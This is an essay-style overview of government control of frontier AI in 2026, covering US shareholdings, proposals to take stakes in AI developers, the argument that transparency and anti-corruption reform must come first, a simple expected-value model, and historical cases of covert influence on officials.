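# Government control of frontier AI and the demand for transparency and anti-corruption reform first

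## What government control of frontier AI means and how far it has gone

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. A general-purpose system can write software, read a contract and plan an experiment, while a narrower one might only recognise faces. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, do most of this work, and private shareholders own all of them. New models overtake old ones every few months, so what a law or share purchase aimed at the frontier needs to cover keeps changing.

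Government control of frontier AI is any arrangement that lets a government decide what a frontier developer builds, releases or withholds. The government may own all, part or none of the developer.

Government control of frontier AI was mostly a specialist subject until 2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces much of the new pressure for it to Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Anthropic did this because it judged the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The article argues that a company that restricts a model this way has already accepted the main premise of state control, that some capabilities matter too much for an ordinary product launch. That inference is a little quick, because Anthropic's restraint could equally be evidence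 that companies can hold back dangerous models by themselves. Still, once everyone agrees that a release should be restricted, it is natural to ask why the seller should be the one to restrict it.

### From rules to full ownership

Governments can get control in at least six ways, listed here roughly by how deeply they reach into a company:

- Regulation sets rules for every developer alike: what to test, what to report, perhaps a licence before release. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters.
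- Contracts and orders bind one company at a time. A government that buys AI can write conditions into the purchase (the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over such conditions in early 2026), and it can sometimes tell a company to restrict a product.
- An equity stake is a holding of shares, with or without votes. One variant, the golden share, carries a veto over certain company decisions however small the holding.
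- A public laboratory builds models with public money and public staff, while private developers carry on beside it.
- A single national project would put all of a country's frontier development into one government-led effort. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
- Nationalisation means that the government takes full ownership of a company or an industry. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for this, on the ground that oligarchs should not hold what he considers a weapon of mass destruction.

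A national project and nationalisation can each happen without the other, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A government could run a national project through contracts with companies that stay privately owned, or it could nationalise three companies and leave them competing with one another.

A government has partial control when it holds power over a private developer through contracts, licences, orders or shares. Some authors call this soft nationalisation.

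### How ownership and control come apart

Soft nationalisation assumes that a government wants control over particular decisions more than it wants to own companies. To guard against foreign spies, officials can demand security clearances for researchers and better protection for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. They can also insist on testing before release if they fear a model is dangerous. Each measure addresses one worry and costs far less than buying a trillion-dollar company, which would also lead to lawsuits and resignations. If this is right, Washington will add one power after another as its national-security fears grow, and it will become hard to distinguish regulating the industry from running it long before anyone proposes a takeover.

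The prediction of soft nationalisation depends heavily on the cost of a takeover, which matters less to officials the more frightened they are. A government convinced that a company was about to build something that could decide a war would probably find the money and a legal justification. Soft nationalisation therefore looks like a better forecast for years of moderate alarm than for a crisis.

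The Cairo Review allows for this by describing a staircase with nationalisation at the top:

1. The government gets to see what developers are doing, through reports, tests and disclosure of computing clusters.
2. It makes some training runs and releases conditional on its permission.
3. It draws companies into classified work, directs part of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power.
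4. It takes ownership, but only if the earlier measures disappoint or a crisis breaks out.

The magazine lists four developments that could lead Washington to take more control of frontier AI: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough or similar shock.

The United States already has examples of government ownership without control and of control without ownership. In August 2025 the government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for 9.9% of its shares, using grants and other federal support that it had awarded but not yet paid. The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reported that Intel's filing described the holding as passive, with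 no board seat and no governance or information rights.

Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quoted Intel board materials about the deal that a shareholder lawsuit had brought to light. They record a Commerce Department lawyer warning Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and advice to the finance chief that "rejection will have consequences". President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign only days before announcing the deal. The materials come from Intel, and the full meeting notes remain under seal, so the government's account is missing. But if the materials are accurate, the government used its power over Intel before it owned any shares. That power came from the grants it had not yet paid and from the benefit to Intel of good relations with the administration.

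Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, is a similar case, although the government holds no shares in it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026 over a relationship with a technology executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after personal outreach from Trump and assurances from senior officials that his return posed no national-security risk, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*. The case gives some idea of how much a president can influence a board on which the government has no seat, although choosing who runs a chip company is different from choosing what a frontier developer releases.

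The closest thing to direct control of a frontier model came in mid-2026, and it too involved no shares. The government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public. Officials believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, but they gave Anthropic no specifics. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm. According to the Cairo Review, cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision between them, and it was not settled who had the authority to make it. The restriction made a model that Anthropic had judged ready for release largely unavailable, and no statute set out how the government should impose it or how Anthropic could contest it.

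### American shareholdings in December 2026

The federal government has bought into private companies before, usually in war or financial crisis and with the approval of Congress, as when it propped up hundreds of banks in 2008, but the present scale is new. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the policy, counted 41 companies in which the second Trump administration has taken stakes, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A Wall Street Journal breakdown carried by Mint lists 43 deals, including warrants (rights to acquire shares later). The two figures are broadly consistent, since the first is for companies and the second is for deals.

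Estimates of how much money the government has committed differ more. In February 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, put the total at about $10 billion, most of it for Intel. The Council on Foreign Relations has since put it at around $30 billion. The later date probably explains part of the gap, because deals picked up during the year.

Most of the companies mine, refine or manufacture things. Mint's breakdown has at least 16 deals in metals, minerals and other natural resources, 14 in semiconductors and nine in quantum computing. The largest quantum deal is a $1 billion commitment to IBM. The terms vary. The government holds a golden share in US Steel, and it agreed to take $400 million of preferred stock plus a warrant in MP Materials, which produces rare-earth magnets. None of the deals that CBS News or Mint names is with a developer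 of frontier models.

Tad DeHaven, an analyst at Cato, told CBS News that the administration assembled this portfolio without congressional approval and called it "completely improvised". DeHaven is an opponent, but a less hostile description in Mint agrees with his. Analysts there say that many deals use custom structures whose legal authority nobody has tested. A few have a firmer legal basis because they extend the established foreign investments of a federal agency, the International Development Finance Corporation. Some Democrats in Congress have asked for documents on several deals, and DeHaven expects closer scrutiny once their party takes both chambers in January 2027.

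Intel's share price explains much of the administration's enthusiasm. The government's stake was worth as much as $61 billion before a sell-off cut its value to roughly $41 billion. Trump told Fortune in May that he "should have asked for more", Malay Mail (2026) reported. The gain benefits the Treasury, but it has no bearing on whether the government can steer Intel, let alone an AI developer.

### Proposals to buy into the AI developers

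In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, released a bill that would give the public shares in frontier AI companies. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock, and put the shares into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the money would pay for dividends to the public, housing and other needs. Sanders also wants the fund to give the public a role in deciding the technology's future, so the proposal concerns control as well as income.

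Trump spoke of "a partnership with the American public". Writing for Reuters, the columnist Mike Dolan described preliminary talks between senior officials and AI companies, including OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, about firms voluntarily giving up shares. Trump's remarks surprised some of the leading companies, four people told the Washington Examiner (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026).

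OpenAI went furthest. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) stated that the company had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* added that Altman wanted other leading developers to put similar stakes into a government-run fund. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI made an offer or only talked about making one, and no deal has followed. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

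The proposals differ greatly in size. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values 2% of a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. At the same valuation, OpenAI's 5% would be worth $150 billion and Sanders's 50% would be worth $1.5 trillion. A 5% holding on Intel's terms would give the government a share of profits but no say in decisions, while half the shares, with voting rights, could give it a large say. Either stake would also give the government a financial interest in the companies' growth, which may conflict with a duty to restrain them.

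Fortune (2026) pointed out that several of these companies lose tens of billions of dollars a year, and suggested that a government purchase of shares would amount to a bailout. This objection is weaker against a gift of shares or a tax paid in stock, because the public puts in no cash.

Trump has since ruled out nationalisation. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that when he was asked on 28 September why the government did not take shares in the leading AI companies as it had in Intel, he answered "I might. Maybe I could do that". In the same interview he told TIME (2026) that regulation "can put you out of business". He is open to owning part of these companies but wary of regulating them, which is nearly the opposite of what soft nationalisation would lead one to expect.

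In late November Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia, and on 1 December Semafor quoted senior White House officials who said that people should take the remark seriously. It is unclear how a deal would work. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* noted that the government paid for its Intel shares with money it already owed the company, and that it has given Nvidia no equivalent funding. Trump has voiced concern about accusations of insider trading, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that Nvidia needs no government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). As of early December Trump had not raised the idea with the company.

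### Control by other means, and in other countries

Outside the stock market, American control remains mostly voluntary, at least formally. An executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day process for developers to give the government access to new models before release, without requiring a license. Several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect this access, whatever the order's wording. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps such as safety audits, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported.

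Sanders plans to revive a bill in January that would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, suspend advanced development until regulators set safety requirements, and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions. Executives who broke the law could face decades in prison, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. If Congress passed it, the bill would give the government more power over frontier AI than any shareholding now under discussion, without giving it ownership of any of the companies.

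China's government steers its mostly private developers through model registration, public purchasing and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review argues that the government has little reason to seize these developers, since a takeover could drive away researchers and slow the work. The IndiaAI Mission, an Indian government programme, subsidises computing power and supports companies and universities that build models for Indian languages. Public institutions in Switzerland and Spain have built their own language models, Apertus and ALIA. Those governments have real control over their models, which are well short of the frontier.

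### The question of reform

The United States government owns stakes in about forty companies, none of them known to be a frontier developer. It has also restricted a frontier model without owning the developer. Nearly every current proposal would give officials more power than this. Whether that is a good idea depends partly on the officials. Trump, for instance, personally holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars while he considers a public stake in the company. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest.

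That holding is at least public. Covert influence means secretly pressuring an official, or secretly giving them a benefit, to change a public decision. Capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Accountability is the ability of voters, legislators or courts to find out what officials did and to sanction them for it. Some people think American government is too exposed to covert influence and capture, and too weak in accountability, to be trusted with such a powerful technology. They want it to become more transparent and less corrupt before it takes control of frontier AI. Others answer that AI is developing too quickly to wait for those reforms.

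## The argument that government must be reformed first

The reform-first argument holds that government control of frontier AI is acceptable only after specified transparency and anti-corruption reforms. The general idea predates the AI debate. Democracy Now!'s *How to Get Our Democracy Back* quotes Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig's 2010 statement that "There will be no change until we change Congress."

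For frontier AI, the argument has four premises:

1. The value of government control depends on whose interests officials serve.
2. The public cannot now verify this well enough.
3. Control of frontier AI would strengthen whoever holds office and would be hard to reverse.
4. Reform could raise the odds that officials serve the public, and could do so in time.

Few writers on frontier AI defend all four together. Most defend one or two of them, often on the way to a different conclusion.

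### Whose interests officials serve

Many supporters of public ownership accept that it does little good if the wrong people control it. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that nationalisation alone would deepen the worst harms of AI under the current administration. It calls for the people whose lives AI reshapes to help decide how developers build and use it, rather than leaving those decisions to elected officials. Meyerson (2026), a democratic socialist, recalls the socialist leader Michael Harrington's remark that "any idiot can nationalize a company" and that the hard part is making it serve society. Meyerson thinks Trump wants stakes in companies mostly for self-aggrandisement, but still supports public co-ownership of AI, partly out of doubt that regulation can keep up with the technology. Supporters can therefore accept that public ownership does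 little good under a bad government without concluding that it must wait for reform.

The Western Journal's *Government-Owned Capitalism* approaches the issue from the right. It supports federal investment in strategic industries but asks whether Americans would trust every future administration with the same power over companies. I would give this point weight because the government keeps that control after the officials who took it leave office.

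 A voter who trusts today's president still has to judge the average official over the decades that government control might last.

Officials can also fail the public without breaking any law. In a discussion published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lessig argued that Congress would be corrupt even if no member took a bribe, because candidates have to please the rich to reach office. If so, stricter bribery laws would not fix the main problem, and reform would have to include campaign finance.

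Even honest officials answer only to their own citizens. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that the United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American nationalised project would exclude everyone else from ownership and influence. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Bostrom compares the options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. World stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a nationalised project scores about 0.96 even if every American has an equal stake. The comparison somewhat overstates how widely markets share influence, since a small shareholder has almost no say in what a company releases. But it shows that "serving the public" means something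 different to an American voter than to a foreigner.

The best test of this premise is whether state-owned enterprises have performed better under clean governments than under corrupt ones. If they did equally well under both, it would matter much less whose interests officials serve.

### What the public can verify

The most consequential government uses of frontier AI will be in the areas that outsiders can see least. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists these areas as the military, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement. Much of this work is secret, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to follow it. The companies that supply the models may not see much either, because government contracts often forbid them to retain data.

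The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for government transparency. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. A government could hardly hide a whole frontier project today, when more than a billion people use AI, but it could still hide the uses that matter most.

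Ordinary business deals can be opaque too. The public learned how officials had pressed Intel to give up shares only because a shareholder lawsuit revealed board materials. The Western Journal has called on the government to disclose who recommends each investment and by what criteria. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes specialised internal audits that go beyond standard government oversight, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks.

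This is evidence that the public would have trouble detecting dishonest officials, not that officials are dishonest. Known cases of covert influence and capture are useful here, especially for learning how long each went undetected and whether voters, legislators or courts acted once it was discovered. These cases are a biased sample because they exclude any that were never discovered.

### What officials would gain

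Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, a short book on democracy under AI, argues that free societies depend on unwritten restraints. Employees refuse unethical tasks or report them, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians. Once an institution automates those jobs, its leaders no longer need anyone's consent. Forethought gives the example of several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. It adds that large bureaucracies are slow, which limits how quickly a leader can impose their will, and that AI could remove this limit.

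Fisher and Forethought mainly describe what happens when governments use AI. A government can buy AI without controlling the developer, so control adds less power than these examples might suggest. It mainly removes the supplier's ability to refuse. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, recount how the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product to meet Pentagon demands. The government could simply have cancelled the contract, but it could have ordered the change if it had controlled Anthropic.

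Losing AI suppliers as a check on government matters less if they were a weak check to begin with, and Forethought doubts that they are well placed to police governments. The argument that AI gives officials more power is therefore stronger than the argument that government ownership would add much more. Whether a later government could reverse the change in ownership is a separate question, and the closest evidence comes from privatisations and emergency powers that have expired.

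### Whether reform could come in time

Fisher argues most explicitly that governance has to change before strong AI arrives, because citizens may lack the power to change it afterwards. Forethought is fairly hopeful that some reforms can pass, because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year and members can attach provisions to them. A Congress controlled by the president's opponents would also have more reason to investigate. The reforms Forethought lists include comprehensive logs of government AI use, protection for national-security whistleblowers who talk to Congress, and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to examine secret deployments.

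These reforms are narrower than the ones Lessig has in mind. Congress could require logs within a year and leave campaign finance unchanged. So reform becomes less likely to arrive in time as reform-first advocates demand more of it.

Limited government capacity is a further obstacle. Tortorici and Scholz (2026), in *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, argue that public agencies have lost funding, now depend on private contractors, and can no longer deliver the transformations that reformers expect. Even an honest agency will have to trust the AI companies if it cannot hire people who understand frontier models.

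Neither Fisher nor Forethought tells governments to stop using AI until reform is complete. Fisher wants the United States to modernise its military and upgrade its checks at the same time, for fear of losing to China. Forethought prefers safeguards that do not slow adoption much. Both support the premise that reform is urgent and possible, but neither concludes that control must wait. The record of past transparency and anti-corruption reforms, particularly how long they took to work, is the main evidence on whether waiting is realistic.

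### A simple model

Suppose that officials who control frontier AI serve the public with probability *p*. Their control is worth *G* to the public if they do and minus *L* if they do not. Private control, under whatever regulation exists, is worth *R*. The expected value of transferring control to the government is then

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

and this exceeds *R* when

*p* > (*R* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

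Suppose, purely for illustration, that *G* = 100, *L* = 100 and *R* = 20. The threshold is then 120/200, or 0.6. If *p* is 0.65, a transfer now is worth 65 − 35 = 30, which is more than the 20 from private control.

Suppose the government tries to reform itself first, with a 50% chance of raising *p* to 0.85 and a 50% chance of leaving it unchanged. A transfer is then worth 85 − 15 = 70 if reform succeeds and still 30 if it fails. Waiting is therefore worth 50 on average, if nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

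Something might. Let *d* be the chance of a disaster during the wait that leaves the public at −100, with no later gains to offset it. Waiting is then worth 50(1 − *d*) − 100*d*, or 50 − 150*d*. This is more than 30 only if *d* is below about 13%. (If the public could suffer the loss of 100 and still benefit from a later transfer, the limit would be 20%.)

Changing one input at a time gives quite different answers:

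| Change to the example | *p* must exceed | Transfer now is worth | Waiting beats transfer now if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 30 | 13% |
| *L* rises to 200 | 0.73 | −5 | No transfer now: private control is better |
| *R* falls to −50 | 0.25 | 30 | 13% |
| Reform has a 10% chance of success | 0.60 | 30 | 3% |
| *p* is already 0.8 | 0.60 | 60 | 3% |

In the original example, a transfer now is acceptable, though waiting is better. The strict form of the reform-first argument is that control is acceptable *only* after reform. This requires *p* to be below the threshold today and above it afterwards. That happens when *L* is 200, because a transfer now is worth −5 but one after successful reform is worth 55. The strict argument therefore depends heavily on how much harm bad officials could do.

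Transparency can be valuable even if it makes no official more honest. Suppose the public thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9. The average is 0.65, so transferring control without knowing which is again worth 30. If disclosure revealed the true figure, the public could transfer control if *p* were 0.9, for a value of 80, and leave it in private hands if *p* were 0.4, for a value of 20. The average value would then be 50, the same as in the reform example.

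The transfer itself may also lower *p*. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier warn that public shareholdings make corporate influence on government more likely. If a public fund gains whenever Nvidia's value rises, they argue, its managers will support chip sales as keenly as any private investor. The relevant *p* is therefore that of a government that already holds the shares, and the government's current record may overstate it.

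People disagree about every input. Those who see private control as rule by a few billionaires set *R* low or negative, in which case even rather untrustworthy officials meet the threshold. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively favours having a government lead the first AGI project if that project might grow into a world government. Fisher's fear of tyranny implies a very large *L*. Doubts about competence lower *G*. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI*, for example, predicts that a government-built AI would be obsolete before it was finished. The estimate of *d* depends on how dangerous frontier AI is and how long reform takes, so people who agree about corruption can still disagree about whether to wait for reform.

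### Opposition to government control even after reform

If private control is worth more than government control at its best, *R* exceeds *G* and the threshold is above 1, so no reform could justify a transfer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, holds roughly this position. In June 2026 he rejected full nationalisation, equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships".

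Thierer worries most that government control would harm innovation. Officials who co-own AI systems would have to decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to pursue and which uses to allow. Reviews and licences would favour existing firms, and the industry would settle into a regulated monopoly. Thierer notes that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms, and thinks that losing this openness to new firms would weaken the United States against its rivals.

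The other objections concern political abuse. Firms would compete to please officials, and officials who influenced AI companies could also influence the information people get from those companies' models. Thierer cites how the administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and how the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage.

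Clean and transparent officials would answer much of the complaint about abuse, but they could still be slow or back the wrong technology. The innovation argument is therefore what separates Thierer from someone who wants reform first.

Thierer cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and prices, as an agency that a reformer chose to abolish. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to fix the board in the late 1970s. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that only abolition would help consumers, and he worked with Congress to dismantle it. Abolition suited a price regulator because competition between airlines could do the board's job. It is less clear that competition between AI developers would keep a dangerous model off the market.

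Huddleston and DeHaven, of the Cato Institute, argue that government should not own AI companies. They see a conflict between holding shares in a company and regulating it, and they fear that a government purchasing office might favour a company in which the government has a stake. They also cite the argument that Senator Sanders's 50% tax, payable in stock, would violate the constitutional ban on taking private property without just compensation. Anti-corruption reform would not resolve that objection, but the objection does not apply to shares that the government buys at a fair price.

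*Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) takes a middle position. It accepts that the case for state control is strongest for frontier models, which could help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen, and weakest for the thousands of firms that build applications on them. Khanna writes that nationalising the frontier developers might make AI safer, but would very likely make it slower to develop and less capable. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much safer AI would become.

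Some socialists reject nationalisation for a different reason. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes AI as a weapon for cheapening labour. On that view, AI would do the same harm under government ownership, even if the officials running it were honest.

### Control now, or control with conditions

Other writers want public ownership without waiting for reform, citing reasons such as fairness and the danger of leaving AI to a few billionaires. Senator Sanders makes this case in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, and Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that any public bailout of the industry should come with nationalisation.

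In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. This is compatible with their warning about shareholdings, because an agency has no share price for officials to protect. But they rely on Congress for rigorous oversight, and Lessig thinks Congress has to change first.

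Reform could also be part of the transfer. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes putting any public stake in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, companies would get no immunity from competition or liability law, and government purchasing would stay open to rivals and leave an audit trail. Forethought wants a template for a government-led project to be prepared before a crisis. The template would spread power across several bodies, require outside audits and include an expiry date.

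If such conditions worked, they would raise *p* or reduce *L* without delay, and there would be little reason to wait for broader reform. But they are hard to enforce. Limits on voting rights do not prevent the kind of pressure officials put on Intel before the government owned any shares, and officials who control the audits can weaken them. Conditions are more credible when a court or legislature can enforce them against the executive, which again requires institutions that are already fairly independent.

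## How officials can be influenced in secret

Conditions on government control protect the public only if the people enforcing them are free of hidden pressure. Someone who covertly influences an official usually gains access to them, offers a benefit or makes a threat, conceals it, and obtains the decision they want. Lobbyists and campaign donors also seek access and decisions, but they act lawfully and mostly in the open.

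Secret influence is hard to detect because each step can look innocent on its own. Officials meet people all day, their relatives have jobs and business partners, and almost every government decision helps somebody. An investigator has to connect a particular benefit to a particular decision, but the people who know about one seldom know about the other. A bank may see an odd payment and a civil servant may get an odd phone call, but neither has any reason to contact the other.

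### Bribery on behalf of a foreign state

The conviction of Robert Menendez, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, is unusually informative because prosecutors had to prove every step of the bribery scheme to a jury. The IRS's *Former U.S. Senator Robert Menendez sentenced to 11 years in prison* (2025) gives the prosecutors' account.

Egyptian officials gained access to Menendez through his private life. In 2018 he began dating Nadine Arslanian, now his wife, who introduced him to her old friend Wael Hana, a businessman with close ties to Egyptian officials. She and Hana then introduced him to those officials. Menendez was useful to Egypt because his leading position on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee let him hold up or release American military aid and arms sales to the country.

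The couple received gold bars, cash, a Mercedes convertible, mortgage payments and a job for Nadine that required little or no work. Egypt indirectly helped to fund this by giving Hana's company a monopoly on certifying American food exports to Egypt as halal, and Hana paid bribes out of the proceeds. Neither Hana nor the company had any experience of halal certification.

Menendez sent messages to Cairo through Nadine and Hana and hid this from his staff and the State Department. In return for the bribes, he secretly wrote a letter for Egypt urging fellow senators to release $300 million in aid. He also passed on sensitive details about staffing at the US embassy in Cairo and let Egyptian officials know that he would approve a weapons sale worth almost $100 million. When the couple came under investigation, they described the bribes as loans.

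Menendez had much less success when he needed other officials to act. A senior agriculture official refused to drop his objections to the halal monopoly, although Egypt kept it in place. New Jersey's attorney general refused to intervene in a fraud case for one of the men paying the bribes. He thought the senator's calls were improper but didn't tell his staff about them, because he wanted to protect the staff from outside influence. His silence was honourable, but it also meant that fewer people knew a senator was interfering in prosecutions. The scheme ran for about four years before the FBI searched the couple's home in June 2022.

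The people who bribed Menendez got the most from him where he could act alone. Likewise, an official who could release or withhold a frontier AI model on their own authority would be a more attractive target than one who needed several colleagues to agree.

The jury found Menendez guilty in July 2024 on counts that included bribery, extortion and acting as a foreign agent (Justice Department, 2024). He is serving 11 years. According to Warren (2026), in *Ex-NJ Sen. Bob Menendez trying to get his 'gold bars' corruption conviction*, his lawyers asked an appeals court that September to throw out the verdict, arguing in part that the Constitution's speech or debate clause protected his actions. The clause stops prosecutors from using a legislator's official acts against them. It is meant to protect Congress from a hostile executive, but it also makes it harder to prove what a legislator did in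 return for a bribe.

### Files on politicians

A threat leaves less evidence than a bribe, since no money has to change hands and the victim usually wants to keep it secret too. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972. He kept files in his office, separate from the bureau's main filing system, that included damaging information about presidents and members of Congress.

William Sullivan, a senior deputy whom Hoover forced out, later described how the FBI could use such material. An agent would visit a senator and say that the bureau had happened to learn something embarrassing about the senator's family and thought the senator would want to know. The agent would demand nothing, but the senator would be careful with the FBI from then on. Sullivan had a grudge, so his account alone isn't conclusive, but the method he described would leave little other evidence.

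The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found better evidence of how the FBI dealt with its overseers. In the mid-1960s, while Senator Edward Long of Missouri was investigating government wiretapping, FBI officials visited him and offered to draft a statement saying he was satisfied with the bureau's conduct. An internal memo later reported that they had "neutralized" the danger of embarrassment from his subcommittee. The case proves that the FBI secretly influenced an overseer, but nothing in the memo shows that officials threatened or blackmailed him.

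Fear of Hoover's files may have influenced legislators more than anything the files contained. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, told colleagues in 1971 that their fear of speaking out had helped the FBI grow more powerful. Nobody can now establish how many legislators kept quiet, or why. Hoover's secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed a large set of his papers after he died and maintained that they were purely personal.

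A government with frontier AI could search old surveillance records for compromising material far faster than Hoover's clerks could. It would still need the records, so limits on what agencies collect and keep would reduce this danger whoever owned the AI developers.

### An agency that searched its overseers' computers

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA made the committee's staff read CIA documents in a CIA building, on CIA computers with a shared drive reserved for the staff. In January 2014 CIA employees searched that drive to find out how the staff had obtained an internal CIA review of the programme.

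Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, described the search on the Senate floor in March. John Brennan, the CIA's director, denied that the agency had hacked Senate computers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the drive, and Brennan apologised. A CIA lawyer had also reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, and the inspector general found that the referral was based on inaccurate information.

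The pressure failed, and the committee published a long summary of its findings that December. But a review board that Brennan appointed recommended disciplining nobody, and the Justice Department brought no charges. Feinstein learned of the search from Brennan himself. Her committee had no way to detect it, because the agency it was investigating ran the computers.

A government AI project could easily have the same problem. Its records would be enormous, and legislators might have to use the project's own models to read them. Whoever ran those models could see what the legislators were looking for.

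### The Emirati investment and the AI chips

The most important current allegation concerns the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the chips that train frontier models. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons co-founded. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who backed the purchase, is the UAE's national security adviser and chairs its leading AI company, G42.

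The public didn't learn of the sale for a year. Weiss (2026) writes in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* that when Fortune asked Eric Trump in May 2025 whether G42 had backed World Liberty, he declined to name the investors. The Wall Street Journal revealed the stake at the end of January 2026, and World Liberty confirmed the deal. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites reports that at least $187 million of the initial payment went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy.

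The American decisions came in stages:

- In May 2025 the two governments announced a framework under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42. That same month World Liberty announced that MGX, another of Tahnoon's firms, would use its digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance.
- In November 2025 the government approved the first large purchase. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.
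- On 10 July 2026 a new rule allowed Emirati government agencies and two Emirati AI companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* identifies the companies as G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Their approval expires in April 2027 unless they become American companies or apply again.

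In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026), the White House says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflict of interest. World Liberty's spokesman says that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the sale and that any link between it and the chips is "100% false". A person close to Witkoff told the newspaper that Witkoff received briefings on the G42 negotiations but was not involved in them. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the Emirati ambassador credited the November approval to sustained work between the two governments.

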